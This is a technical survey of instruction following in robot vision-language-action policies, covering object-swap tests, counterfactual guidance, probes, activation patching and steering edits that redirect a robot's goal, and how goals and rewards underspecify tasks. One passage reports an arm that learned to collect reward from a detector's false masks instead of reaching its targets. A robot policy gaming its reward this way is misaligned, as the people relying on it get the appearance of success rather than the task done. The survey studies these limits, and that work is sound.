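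A better language model didn't solve this. Guo and colleagues asked several models 20 questions about the objects in a scene. The vision-language part of the fine-tuned π0.5 answered three correctly, while Qwen3-VL, a newer vision-language model, answered 19. But a robot policy built on Qwen3-VL had an intent score of 6% after the objects were swapped, compared with 76% for π0.5 trained on the same tasks. Training it to answer questions alongside the robot tasks didn't help, and doubling the number of demonstrations didn't close the gap for π0.5.

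All of this training used limited variation in layout, and Guo and colleagues didn't test whether more would help. That seems the obvious thing to try, since a policy trained with the cup on only one side of the plate can succeed without learning to distinguish the spatial relation from the location. They also ran a small test on a physical robot, where π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 trials with training instructions and 6 of 40 with new ones. The two sets contained different tasks, so some of that gap may be due to differences in difficulty.

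When a policy ignores instructions only because one task dominates its training data, a few demonstrations of the alternatives can help a lot. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of the usual task in each physical scene and varied the number of demonstrations of each alternative task. Across four alternative tasks, the policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of them, 8 of 40 with one each, and 22 of 40 with two each.

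*LangForce* tries to get a similar effect without new recordings. It adds 64 learned tokens to the vision-language model and passes only their activations to the action network. In one version of each training example, the tokens come before the instruction and can attend only to the image. In the other, they come after it and can attend to both. Training on the first version also raises

$$\log p(L \mid V, Q) - \log p(L \mid V)$$

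where $Q$ stands for the tokens' activations. This is large when the information used to choose the action makes the instruction easier to predict than the image alone does. Only the version that can attend to the instruction runs on the robot, so there is no extra cost at run time.

On SimplerEnv, a simulator for testing policies trained on recordings of physical robots, the method raised success from 55.2% to 66.5%. It is unclear how much of this gain came from better instruction following. A model trained without language scored near zero there, which suggests that the words matter, but Park and colleagues cite evidence that policies can often complete the standard tasks without instructions. In *RoboFollow*, LangForce's intent score on recombined instructions was 19%, below the 31% of the ordinary model with the same vision-language backbone.

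### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

Fang and colleagues propose a correction at run time, called counterfactual action guidance. It computes one action $a_{V,L}$ with the instruction and another, $a_V$, without it. The difference between them is an estimate of what the words contribute, and the method enlarges it:

$$a = a_V + \omega\,(a_{V,L} - a_V)$$

With $\omega = 1$, this is the ordinary action. Suppose the arm would move 4 cm left towards its usual target without an instruction, and 3 cm left when told to get something on the right. It then moves 2.5 cm left with $\omega = 1.5$, the value used for π0.5, and 1 cm left with $\omega = 3$, the value used for OpenVLA-OFT. A larger $\omega$ weakens the habit further, but too large a value makes the movements inaccurate.

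The simplest way to get $a_V$ is to run the same policy with a blank instruction. A separate policy trained without language works better:

| π0.5 on LIBERO-CF | Touched the named object | Completed the requested task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| Same policy, blank instruction | 40.5 | 16.8 | 43.5 |
| Separate policy without language | 46.3 | 21.7 | 36.2 |

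Guidance with the separate policy lowered success on the old task by almost 25 points but raised success on the requested one by only 8.5, so in many trials the robot stopped doing the old task but still failed at the requested one. Average success rose more on a physical robot, by 17.2 points. Guidance also added to the benefit of extra demonstrations. With two for each alternative task, it raised success from 22 to 30 of 40 trials. Computing each action chunk takes about 130 milliseconds with guidance instead of 80, and the separate policy nearly doubles the memory needed.

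The method depends on $a_V$ representing a habit worth subtracting, as it does in LIBERO's usual scenes. In a *RoboFollow* scene with 16 possible tasks, a policy without an instruction has no basis for choosing one, so subtracting its action adds noise. When Guo and colleagues applied a similar form of guidance to π0.5 with $\omega = 1.5$, the policy's intent score fell from 94% to 44% even on the training tasks. Guidance may therefore be most useful for policies trained on poor data.

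### Instructions about how to act

An instruction can also specify how to do a task. For example, a robot told to "put the carrot on the plate" might also be told to "grasp the carrot by its green end." Park and colleagues tested whether five VLAs could use such advice. Two of the five, LangForce and InstructVLA, were designed to follow instructions better.

They took failed attempts in SimplerEnv and had a language model write a correction for each, based on a video of the failure. They then repeated each attempt with the correction added to the instruction. For comparison, they tried a version with the correction reversed, such as "right" instead of "left", and a plain retry with different random noise. The table gives the percentage of failed attempts that succeeded when repeated.

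| Policies | Plain retry | Correction | Reversed correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three general VLAs | 28.2 | 12.8 | 11.8 |
| Two VLAs designed for instruction following | 11.2 | 6.8 | 3.4 |

The retry had an advantage because it used new noise, while the corrected attempts kept the noise that had led to failure. Comparing good advice with reversed advice is fairer, and that difference was not statistically clear for any of the five policies. One policy recovered more often with the reversed advice. The researchers checked 50 of the corrections by hand, and 44 matched the actual failure.

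Park and colleagues suspected that the training data was the cause. A typical recording has a single instruction, even though the arm approaches, grasps, lifts and releases, so the policy can learn from the instruction which task to do but hardly how to do it. The researchers therefore split 43,771 recordings into segments and added a sentence describing the movement in each, 272,662 in all, without changing the recorded actions.

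After this training, in about 84% of cases the arm moved further in the advised direction when given a correction than when given the opposite one. For policies trained equally long on the original instructions, the figure was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. This is good evidence that changing only the descriptions can make actions respond to advice. But the advice still wasn't very useful, since corrections now rescued 12.1% of failed attempts, still fewer than the 14.4% rescued by simply retrying.

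The response to instructions was also narrow. Park and colleagues built three tasks, called SIMPLER-IN, in which the camera image doesn't contain the information needed to act correctly. In one, the arm must avoid an invisible barrier by approaching a carrot from the side named in the instruction. Whenever any policy picked up the carrot, the arm passed over the barrier. In the other two, the instruction specifies which end of the carrot to grasp or which half of a towel to put a spoon on. The retrained policies followed it in 35% and 44% of their successful attempts, respectively, compared with the roughly 50% expected if they had ignored it.

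Most of the added sentences described directions of movement, and few mentioned parts of objects or which side to approach from. The policies seem to have learned the kinds of advice in their training data and little else. With only 24 attempts per policy and task, small improvements could have gone unnoticed.

### A language model that directs the robot

Many proposed systems use a general vision-language model to monitor the robot and give it its next instruction. This can work only if the robot's policy responds to the instructions. Park and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL in this role in two ways. When it intervened only after detecting a failure, success rates changed little, by between −4.2 and +2.1 percentage points. When it gave a new instruction at every check, success rates fell by 12 to 17 points for all five policies.

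Under constant direction, the retrained policies lost an average of 2 points, compared with 13 for the policies trained on the original instructions. Three of the five retrained policies gained slightly, and the largest gain was from 47.2% to 51.0%. But the publicly released version of that policy, which had a different training run, reached 65.3% without a director. Some of the director's instructions may also have been wrong, since it had to judge each situation as it happened.

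Kim and colleagues got a larger gain when GPT-6 Astra directed π0.5. Their more detailed training labels may have prepared the policy for such instructions, but they also used a much stronger model to give the instructions, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

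## Where the goal is held inside the network and how it can be changed

Jiang and colleagues could read the new object's name from π0.5's activations even when the arm reached for the old object. Researchers find out which activations affect the arm by changing them and observing what the robot does.

### Reading activations and changing them

To tell several goals apart from a network's activations $h$, a linear probe learns a list of weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each goal $k$, and computes

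$$p(k \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot h + b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot h + b_j)}$$

If the probe is accurate on new data, weighted sums of the activations are enough to distinguish the goals, but later layers may not use those sums. For example, Jin, Liang and Shen (2026), in *STAGE*, trained probes on OpenVLA's activations just before it outputs an action, using pairs of instructions that name different objects in the same scene. The probes identified the named object every time. But switching the object changed the action by more than the 95th percentile for harmless rewordings in only 8% of cases, compared with the 5% expected from rewording alone.

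Activation patching tests whether particular activations affect the action. For example, a researcher runs the network on an image with the instruction "put the mug on the top shelf" and saves its activations. They then run it on the same image with "put the mug on the bottom shelf", but overwrite some of the activations with the saved ones. If the action becomes the one for the top shelf, those activations were enough to change it. If the action stays the same, those activations may still encode the goal, because the network can hold a second copy elsewhere or may already have used the information in an earlier layer.

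Patching needs a run with the other instruction on every new image. A steering vector avoids this. The researcher averages the difference between the activations under the two instructions, $h_d$ and $h_c$, over many images, and adds the result to the activations in later runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \beta v, \qquad v = \text{mean}(h_d - h_c)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the change. If this works, one fixed change is enough to switch between the goals in many situations. If it fails, the right change may differ from image to image, or $\beta$ may be wrong.

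All three methods require the researcher to choose the goals in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

$$h \approx \sum_i z_i d_i, \qquad \text{with at most } k \text{ of the } z_i \text{ nonzero}$$

Some features respond to recognisable things, such as the word "stove", and a researcher can then strengthen, remove or exchange them. But a feature may not correspond to a single concept, and the SAE never reconstructs an activation exactly. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) replaced OpenVLA's activations with SAE reconstructions that captured 87–96% of their variance. The robot then failed every task unless the replacement was in the last layer. OpenVLA rounds each number in an action to one of 256 values, so a small error can select the wrong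 value, and the errors compound over the seven numbers.

### The maze-solving network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network of 3.5 million parameters that moves through a maze towards a piece of cheese. The network has no separate goal input, since the cheese is part of the image. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner.

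About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16. Mini and colleagues inspected them and found 11 with high values at the location of the cheese. They replaced the values in these 11 grids with activations from other mazes and checked the agent's most likely action at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. This action changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The grids therefore affect the agent mostly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

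Raising a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to draw the agent to the matching part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than editing all 11 grids, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

Steering vectors worked in only one direction. Mini and colleagues computed the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese. Subtracting this vector often made the agent ignore the cheese, but adding it didn't make the agent more likely to go there. A vector for the top-right corner worked only when added. So even if a vector clearly affects a goal, it may not be able to both strengthen and weaken it.

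### Where OpenVLA holds the task

*Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) looks for the goal in a much larger network, a 7-billion-parameter version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO-Goal, where the scene alone doesn't identify the task. At every step, a program checked whether the robot had completed any of the ten tasks, so it also recorded when the robot completed the wrong one. With ordinary instructions, the robot succeeded in 78% of 352 attempts and completed none of the ten tasks in the rest.

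OpenVLA passes the image and the instruction through 32 layers and then outputs an action one number at a time. The first number comes from the activations at the last token of the prompt. To find out where the information for this number is held, Srivastava and Aqlan ran the network on the same image with two instructions, $c$ and $d$. They copied some of the activations from the run with $d$ into the run with $c$, and measured

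$$\rho = \frac{\text{LD} - \text{LD}_c}{\text{LD}_d - \text{LD}_c}$$

LD is the network's score for the first number that $d$ leads to, minus its score for the first number that $c$ leads to. $\text{LD}_c$ and $\text{LD}_d$ are the values of LD in the unedited runs on $c$ and $d$. A $\rho$ of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a $\rho$ of 1 means it had the same effect as changing the instruction.

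Patching the words that differ between the instructions gave a median $\rho$ of 0.94 after layer 8 and 0.69 after layer 12, but only 0.18 from layer 16 onwards. Patching the last prompt token gave 0.04 after layer 8 and 0.77 from layer 16 onwards. So the information that determines the first number moves from the instruction to the end of the prompt, mostly between layers 12 and 16.

### Why changing the first number doesn't change the task

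In 18 attempts, patching the last prompt token after layer 16 never made the robot do the other task. The patch moved the first of the six numbers that Srivastava and Aqlan measured 95% of the way to its value for the other task, but the other five moved by at most 4%.

This happens because OpenVLA feeds each number back in as a new token before it computes the next one. Every new token can attend to the whole prompt, including the instruction tokens, which still contain the old task. The patch therefore changes the first number, but the rest of the action follows the original instruction.

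The first three numbers move the gripper along three axes. Suppose the old task requires a movement of (3, 1, −2) cm and the new one (−2, 4, 1) cm. After the patch, the gripper moves by roughly (−2, 1, −2) cm, which is wrong for both tasks. The same conflict recurs at the next step.

Patching all the text tokens after layer 16 didn't help either, again in 18 attempts. By then it's probably too late, because the new tokens can collect the old task from the instruction in earlier layers, which the patch doesn't touch. Two other approaches did work:

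| Edit | Layer | Attempts redirected to the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vectors added to the instruction tokens | 8 | 12 of 18 |
| Fixed vectors in later layers, or a single patch of the prompt | 12 to 20 | 0 of 158 |
| Patch repeated at every action token | 16 | 7 of 18 |
| Patch repeated at every action token | 24 | 15 of 18 |

The edit at layer 8 works because it comes before the task information leaves the instruction tokens, so all later tokens receive the new task. It redirected 12 of 18 attempts, the same number as patching those tokens. The edit at layer 24 instead replaces the old task in each action token after the token has received it. This requires running the network with the other instruction at every step and copying activations that have already passed through three quarters of its layers. The result is useful evidence about where the goal is held, but anyone who can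 make this edit could give the robot the other instruction instead.

Of the 158 failures, 122 came from adding fixed vectors of various kinds and strengths, and the other 36 came from the two patches of the prompt. One set of vectors shifted every number by 47% to 100% of the required amount on recorded images but never redirected the robot, so success on single images is a poor guide to success over a whole task.

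Most of these tests used only three pairs of tasks and 18 attempts per edit. An edit that failed in all 18 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 18%. The exact layers are also specific to this model.

### The effect of "not"

Srivastava and Aqlan also told the robot what not to do, with instructions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". In 95 of 120 attempts (79%), it carried out the forbidden task. In the other 25, it completed no task. The rate ranged from 12 of 20 attempts when the instruction used "don't" to 27 of 30 when it used "do not".

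Even the 25 attempts in which the robot completed no task are weak evidence that it obeyed, since it also often fails when asked to do something. In 92 cases with matching tasks and starting positions, it did the task 76 times when forbidden to and 81 times when given the plain instruction. This difference could easily be due to chance.

The activations showed the same pattern. A probe trained on ordinary attempts gave task X a probability of at least 0.73 at every tested layer up to layer 28, whether the instruction was "X", "please X" or "not X". When the instruction named another task, the probability was at most 0.05. The network did represent the word "not", which a separate probe could detect perfectly at layer 4 and with 76% accuracy at layer 28, but the word didn't suppress the task it was supposed to forbid.

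The goal probe wasn't trained on negated instructions, so its reading alone would be weak evidence, but the robot's behaviour is more convincing. The fine-tuning data contained only ten instructions, none with a negation, so a model trained on prohibitions might behave differently. The experiment also covers only one model in one simulated scene. OpenVLA isn't the only model that fails this way, though. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts.

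A goal probe could raise an alarm when its reading doesn't match what the robot is allowed to do. With negated instructions, the alarm flagged all 95 forbidden tasks but also all 25 attempts in which the robot did nothing forbidden, so searching the instruction for the word "not" would have worked equally well.

The alarm was more informative when the researchers changed the instruction partway through an attempt. The robot followed the new instruction only 35% of the time. The researchers compared attempts where it ignored the change with attempts at the same pair of tasks where it followed the change, and the probe gave the former the higher alarm score 88% of the time. But a probe that used only the words of the instruction and image features from a separate network did so 87% of the time, so access to OpenVLA's activations brought no clear benefit.

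### Restoring a missing goal

Setting the goal with an edit is easier if the instruction doesn't name one. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length and tried to restore the goal by editing one layer. They computed the average difference between the activations with the real instruction and those with the filler, then added it to the activations while the model received only the filler. Besides π0.5, GR00T N1.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, they tested two smaller VLAs, SmolVLA and X-VLA. The table shows success rates in per cent.

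| Model | Filler only | Filler and goal edit | Filler and random edit | Real instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8 | 75 | 4 | 93 |
| SmolVLA | 0 | 52 | 0 | 92 |
| X-VLA | 2 | 56 | 3 | 96 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 | 93 | 10 | 91 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 20 | 27 | 20 | 100 |

The edit worked on four of the five models. Random edits of the same size and edits taken from a different task didn't work, so the improvement came from the information in the edit.

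The goal took a different form in each network. In π0.5, the same direction could be used at every instruction token to change the goal. In SmolVLA, each position needed its own vector, and a single direction failed in all 150 attempts. X-VLA's encoder spreads the instruction into the image tokens, so the edit had to include those too.

The failure on OpenVLA-OFT is puzzling, because Srivastava and Aqlan could change the goal of the original OpenVLA at layer 8. Unlike the original, OpenVLA-OFT lets image and instruction tokens attend to each other, and it outputs all the numbers of an action at once. Either difference might explain the failure. The test was also small, with three attempts per task.

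Grant and colleagues point out that they supplied a goal only where none was stated. They also took each edit from attempts at the same task in the same scene, so the policy could already produce the behavior the edit was meant to cause.

### Overriding a stated goal

Overriding an instruction is harder because the text supplies the old goal again at every step. The successful OpenVLA edits did override instructions, and in *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) did the same in π0.5 by editing the features of a single phrase. In one scene, the robot was told to pick up the bowl on the stove, and another bowl stood on a wooden cabinet. They left the instruction unchanged but replaced the SAE features of "stove" with those of "wooden cabinet".

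With the best set of features in the first layer (layer 0), the robot picked up the bowl on the cabinet in 20 of 20 attempts, compared with none when random features were used. In the scenes where the full swap worked well, erasing the old word's features without adding the new ones redirected the robot in at most 1 of 20 attempts, so the robot wasn't just switching to the only alternative.

Success depended heavily on the choice of features. Selecting 16 features per word in the same way gave only 8 of 20 successes in the reverse direction, from the cabinet to the stove. Using more features raised this to 20 of 20, but the larger set did worse in the original direction. A steering vector at twice its natural size, which doesn't require an SAE, redirected the robot in 8 to 10 of 10 attempts.

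To test how deep such edits work, Perales Valdes and Garg patched each of the 18 layers in π0.5's language model, numbered 0 to 17. Patching the goal word worked up to layer 6 when the word gave a location, but only up to layer 2 when it named an object. Patching the image tokens as well worked up to layer 13 in both cases. Image tokens in π0.5 can attend to the instruction, so the goal apparently spreads to them in the early layers, and changing only the word in later layers leaves the old goal in the image tokens. SAE edits followed a similar pattern, with some success at layer 5 and none at layer 11. Grant and colleagues likewise found that their π0.5 edit worked at layers 2 and 5 but not at 9 or 13.

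These results come from scenes where the instruction clearly matters. Perales Valdes and Garg used only scenes where π0.5 succeeded at most three times in ten without an instruction. For the tasks that name an object, they also required that changing the written instruction always redirected the robot. In the target-replacement tests, the instruction had little effect on π0.5, and an edit that imitates a different instruction can't be expected to do more than that instruction would.

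This probably explains much of the weak effect of patching in *STAGE*. In 100 cases, Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations at layer 16 with those from a run that named a different object. The patched action moved towards the action for the new object in only 37 cases. But changing the instruction itself had noticeably altered the action in only 8, so there was little for the patch to transfer. Srivastava and Aqlan's single patch of the prompt also failed at layer 16. Jin and colleagues call their test preliminary and don't claim that it shows the network ignores the information.

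Overriding has also worked in another model, MolmoAct2. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares SAEs with a method whose features each cover three directions instead of one, which suits quantities like position that can't be described by a single number. The robot was told to put one object in a basket, but the noun's activations were edited to specify another. The robot put the other object in the basket in 75% of 60 trials with SAE features, and in 93% with three-dimensional features.

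The researchers found three places in MolmoAct2 where an edit could change the target. The noun's activations at layer 3 determine which object the robot looks for, the image tokens at layer 7 determine where each object appears to be, and a token at layer 23 determines where the arm should go. But they tested the edits at layers 7 and 23 only on the first predicted movement. The OpenVLA results show that an edit can pass such a test and still fail to change the task.

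### A new goal or just a new movement

When an edit makes a robot do a different task, the robot may have a new goal or may only be repeating a movement. To distinguish the two, Grant and colleagues recorded activations from π0.5's action expert, the part that produces the movements, while the robot did one task. They then inserted those activations while the robot had a different scene and instruction. The robot followed the path of the recorded task 99.6% of the time, compared with 52% for SmolVLA and 57% for GR00T.

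They then repeated the test on a physical arm, with the object moved 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recorded task. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's original position and closed its gripper on nothing or on whatever else was there. Without the inserted activations, the arm went to the object's new position. The activations had overridden the instruction, but they encoded a movement to a fixed location, not the goal of picking up that object.

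Moving the objects is therefore a good check on any claim to have edited a goal. The MolmoAct2 edits passed this check, because the robot still found the object that the edit specified when the objects and the basket were in random positions in each trial. The OpenVLA edits haven't been tested this way. The objects in LIBERO-Goal stay in much the same places, so a robot can do the other task by repeating a familiar path.

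## What a goal leaves unspecified

The instruction "put the mug on the shelf" doesn't specify the mug's final orientation, the robot's route, or how careful the robot should be around a nearby vase. The policy's training usually determines these details.

### A goal as a set of states

A goal amounts to the set of states its success test accepts:

$$S_g = \{\, s : f_g(s) = 1 \,\}$$

Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Rearrangement*, define household tasks this way. The robot has to bring a room into any one of a set of acceptable states, but it receives only a description of that set, such as a photograph or a sentence. For a goal embedding, the set consists of every state whose own embedding lies within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the goal's:

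$$S_z = \{\, s : \|\varphi(s) - \varphi(g)\| \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

States with the same goal embedding can differ in anything the encoder drops. Suppose a kitchen has ten features with two possible values each, which gives 1,024 states. If the embedding keeps three of the features exactly and drops the other seven, each of the eight possible codes stands for $2^7 = 128$ states.

Suppose the encoder records only whether the mug is on the shelf, whether it is upright, and whether the lamp is on. The person wants the mug on the shelf, upright, unbroken and within reach, and doesn't care about the lamp. The goal's code matches 128 states, but the mug is unbroken and within reach in only 32 of them. Another 32 states would suit the person just as well, but the code excludes them because the lamp is off.

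If the robot ended up in one of the 128 states at random, it would satisfy the person a quarter of the time. But a trained policy doesn't choose at random, and the same goal vector can lead to different outcomes depending on how the policy was trained. If it learned from recordings of people who put mugs down gently near the front of the shelf, it will probably do the same, even though its goal input includes neither detail. If it learned by trial and error with this embedding distance as its reward, it gets as much reward for a mug that cracks on landing as for an intact one.

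### What can be missing

A goal photograph includes details that don't matter, such as a lamp in the background. A goal given as numbers can have the same problem. In CartPole, a simple task where a cart has to balance a pole, the original reward depends only on keeping the pole up. *State Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had to replace this reward with a goal state, and chose the state whose four numbers are all zero. That goal also requires the cart to be at the centre of the track, which the original task doesn't.

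A photograph can also hide details that matter. Batra and colleagues point out that an object outside the picture could be anywhere out of view, and that it is hard to show that one thing should be inside another. For example, a closed cupboard looks the same with or without a mug in it. *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation* (Krantz, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem for robots that have to find a place from a picture. Earlier tasks used pictures taken at random locations, some of which showed only a wall or a hallway. Krantz and colleagues therefore photographed one object at a time and kept only pictures in which the object was large enough and most of its surface was visible. For an average chair, 17 of 178 candidate pictures remained.

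Even a clear picture of a bed could mean "stand where the camera stood", "go to this bed" or "go to any bed". Krantz and colleagues chose "go to this bed", so stopping at another bed counts as a failure. With the goal defined this way, their baseline network still succeeded in only 5.5% of attempts in new homes.

A photograph of the goal doesn't include a tolerance. An error of 5 cm may be fine for a mug on a shelf, but a mug that has to go under a coffee machine may need to be within 1 cm. For an embedding, the tolerance is a distance in latent space, which doesn't correspond to a fixed number of centimetres.

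A goal can also leave the route unspecified. Batra and colleagues deliberately take no position on which states the robot passes through. A vase broken along the way would still be broken at the end, so a more complete success test could detect it, but wasted time and a drained battery may not show in a picture of the final scene.

A goal also leaves open whether its outcome has to last. In the contrastive method of Eysenbach and colleagues, the objective amounts to reaching the goal and staying there. *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead ends the attempt as soon as the agent reaches any accepted state. The goal photograph could be the same in both cases, but under the second rule a mug that touches the right spot and then rolls off the shelf would count as a complete success.

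Finally, a person may care how the robot acts and what it must not do. A sentence can state both, but the policies in earlier sections often made little use of advice about how to act and carried out tasks they had been told not to do.

The table compares the three forms of goal. The last column assumes that the vector comes from encoding a final scene.

| Left open | Photograph | Sentence | Vector |
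|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the lamp matters | Shows the lamp, but not whether it matters | Usually leaves it out | Depends on whether the encoder kept it |
| Whether the mug is clean inside | Often hidden | Can include it | Missing if the picture hid it or the encoder dropped it |
| How exact the match must be | Missing | Can include it, often vaguely | Set separately, as a latent distance |
| Route, side effects and cost | Shows only what remains at the end | Can include them | At most what the picture showed |
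| Whether the mug must stay there | Missing | Can include it | Set by the training objective |
| How to hold the mug | Usually missing | Can include it | Usually missing |
| What the robot must not do | Missing | Can include it | Missing |

A sentence can specify every relevant detail, but few people would say that much. Batra and colleagues give the example "move the chair to the right of the sofa", which many positions satisfy. As an alternative, they describe listing conditions that a program can check, such as *on(plate1, table1)*. Another option is to let the robot explore the room in its goal state and later ask it to restore that state. This gives the robot far more information than one photograph, but it doesn't identify which details matter. They suggest also letting the robot explore rooms that are not in the goal state, so that it can learn which differences are important.

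### Why short goals are useful

A goal is useful because it leaves things out. Nobody could list every property of a kitchen, and most of them don't need to change. If any spot on the shelf will do, the robot can pick one that is empty and easy to reach, whereas a goal that fixed every detail might be impossible to achieve. Batra and colleagues expect a goal to have far fewer dimensions than the state because it needn't specify every object in the room.

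Leaving a detail out of a goal is harmless if the person doesn't care about it or the robot won't disturb it. It can be harmful if the detail is a vase on the shortest route to the shelf. The person doesn't mention the vase because any human helper would walk around it, but training a policy only to reach the shelf doesn't teach it to do that. The harm from an omission therefore depends on whether the robot's training gives it the habits that people take for granted.

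### What a reward can express that a goal can't

A goal only divides states into those that meet it and those that don't, whereas a reward can rank many outcomes. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) describe a small gridworld with a goal square and a fire. If the task is only to reach the goal as fast as possible, walking into the fire is no worse than standing still forever, because neither reaches the goal. A reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire makes walking into the fire worse. A reward can also penalize a broken vase as much as a hundred extra steps.

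Rewards have limits too. Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. One such task is "always move in the same direction" in a grid where the state is just the agent's position. The agent may go left, right, up or down, as long as it never changes direction, and no Markov reward makes exactly these four policies better than all others.

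A version with mugs shows why. A robot puts away one mug each morning and one each evening, and the person wants them on different shelves but doesn't mind which goes where. Suppose the state includes only the time of day. Let $m$ be the value of the morning choice and $e$ the value of the evening choice. The values of the two acceptable patterns then add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones:

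$$(m_{\text{top}} + e_{\text{bottom}}) + (m_{\text{bottom}} + e_{\text{top}}) = (m_{\text{top}} + e_{\text{top}}) + (m_{\text{bottom}} + e_{\text{bottom}})$$

If both patterns on the left have the highest possible value, both patterns on the right must have it too. The reward can't favour using different shelves without also favouring one of the orders.

The obvious fix is to add the morning mug's location to the state, so that the evening reward can depend on it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a response to these results, also describes a counterexample that disappears once the state includes more information. Behaviour can also be scored with several numbers instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that, apart from degenerate cases, such a reward exists for every set of acceptable deterministic policies.

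The problem also arises outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting some sets had no matching reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. But a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments without any single reward that works in both, which is a difficulty for a robot that has to work in many kitchens.

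Even when a suitable reward exists, it may not be the obvious one. In one test, the agent slipped sideways 35% of the time, and the acceptable policies were extremely careful near the fire. The usual reward of +1 and −1 produced slightly different policies, while a reward designed by the algorithm produced the acceptable ones.

### Putting a whole reward into the vector

If the policy's input vector represents a reward instead of a goal state, it can include the vase as well as the mug. Di Ventura and colleagues describe several methods that do this. The simplest uses *successor features*. A designer or a learning algorithm first chooses a list of features $x$ that describe each step, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

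$$r(s,a,s') = x(s,a,s')^\top w$$

For a policy $\pi$, the successor features $\psi^\pi$ are the discounted totals of these features that the policy can expect to collect. Multiplying them by the weights gives the value of an action under that policy:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t x_t\right], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

Suppose the features are "mug arrives on the shelf", "vase breaks" and "one step passes", and $\gamma = 0.99$. A direct route takes 10 steps and breaks the vase halfway, so its successor features are about (0.90, 0.95, 9.6). A detour takes 20 steps and leaves the vase intact, which gives (0.82, 0, 18.2). With the weights (1, 0, −0.01), the direct route is worth 0.81 and the detour 0.64. Changing the weight on "vase breaks" to −5 lowers the direct route to about −3.9 and leaves the detour at 0.64. The robot can then switch to the detour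 without further training.

In this form, the method has to compare policies one by one. *Universal successor features* avoid this by training a single policy that takes $w$ as an input, much as a goal-conditioned policy takes $\varphi(g)$. The approach is limited by its list of features, so no choice of weights can protect the vase if the list leaves it out.

*Forward-backward representations* don't need such a list. They learn a vector $B(s)$ for every state and a function $F$ that, combined with $B$, predicts how often a policy will visit each state in the future. The vector for a reward $r$ is the average of the state vectors, weighted by reward:

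$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\left[B(s)\, r(s)\right]$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of states in the data. The policy then takes the action with the highest value of $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$. If only one state $g$ has a reward, $z_r$ is a multiple of $B(g)$, so an ordinary goal embedding is a special case. States with a broken vase can have a negative reward, which pushes the vector away from theirs.

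In theory this can represent any reward that depends on the state, although the limits Abel and colleagues found still apply. In practice the vectors have a limited length and the networks make errors. When Di Ventura and colleagues compared methods in a small gridworld, the methods had similar total errors and differed mainly in where those errors came from.

Obtaining the vector is the harder problem. The formula requires rewards for states from across the data, but a person might label only a few. Suppose someone labels 20 scenes and the vase is intact in all of them. Any successor-feature weight for a broken vase then fits the labels equally well. A fitting method that favors small weights, as many do, sets this weight to 0, and the robot becomes indifferent to whether the vase breaks. The error on the 20 labels is zero, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

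Watching the robot may not reveal the mistake either. Di Ventura and colleagues note that different rewards can produce indistinguishable behaviour. In a room without a vase, a robot with a vase weight of 0 acts exactly like one with a weight of −5.

### Marking the object that matters

Marking the target object is one way to remove irrelevant details from an image goal. In *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025) add a mask to each camera image, which is a black-and-white layer with the target's area filled in. An object detector updates the mask at every step. The policy learns to move towards the marked area, whatever object is there.

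In simulation, the arm came within 10 cm of the target in 99.9% of trials, for both training objects and new ones. Policies that received the target as a close-up photograph, a text embedding or an arbitrary code learned poorly. A physical arm reached 96% of the training objects and 92% of the new ones, with a looser limit of 15 cm. The size of the mask can also serve as a reward, because the mask grows as the camera on the arm approaches the object. This requires a good detector. When one detector often marked the wrong things, an arm learned to collect reward from the false masks and failed to reach its targets.

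The mask removes the lamp from the goal, but also everything else except the object's location. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that the mask doesn't specify whether to reach for a cup's handle or its middle.

### Many examples of success

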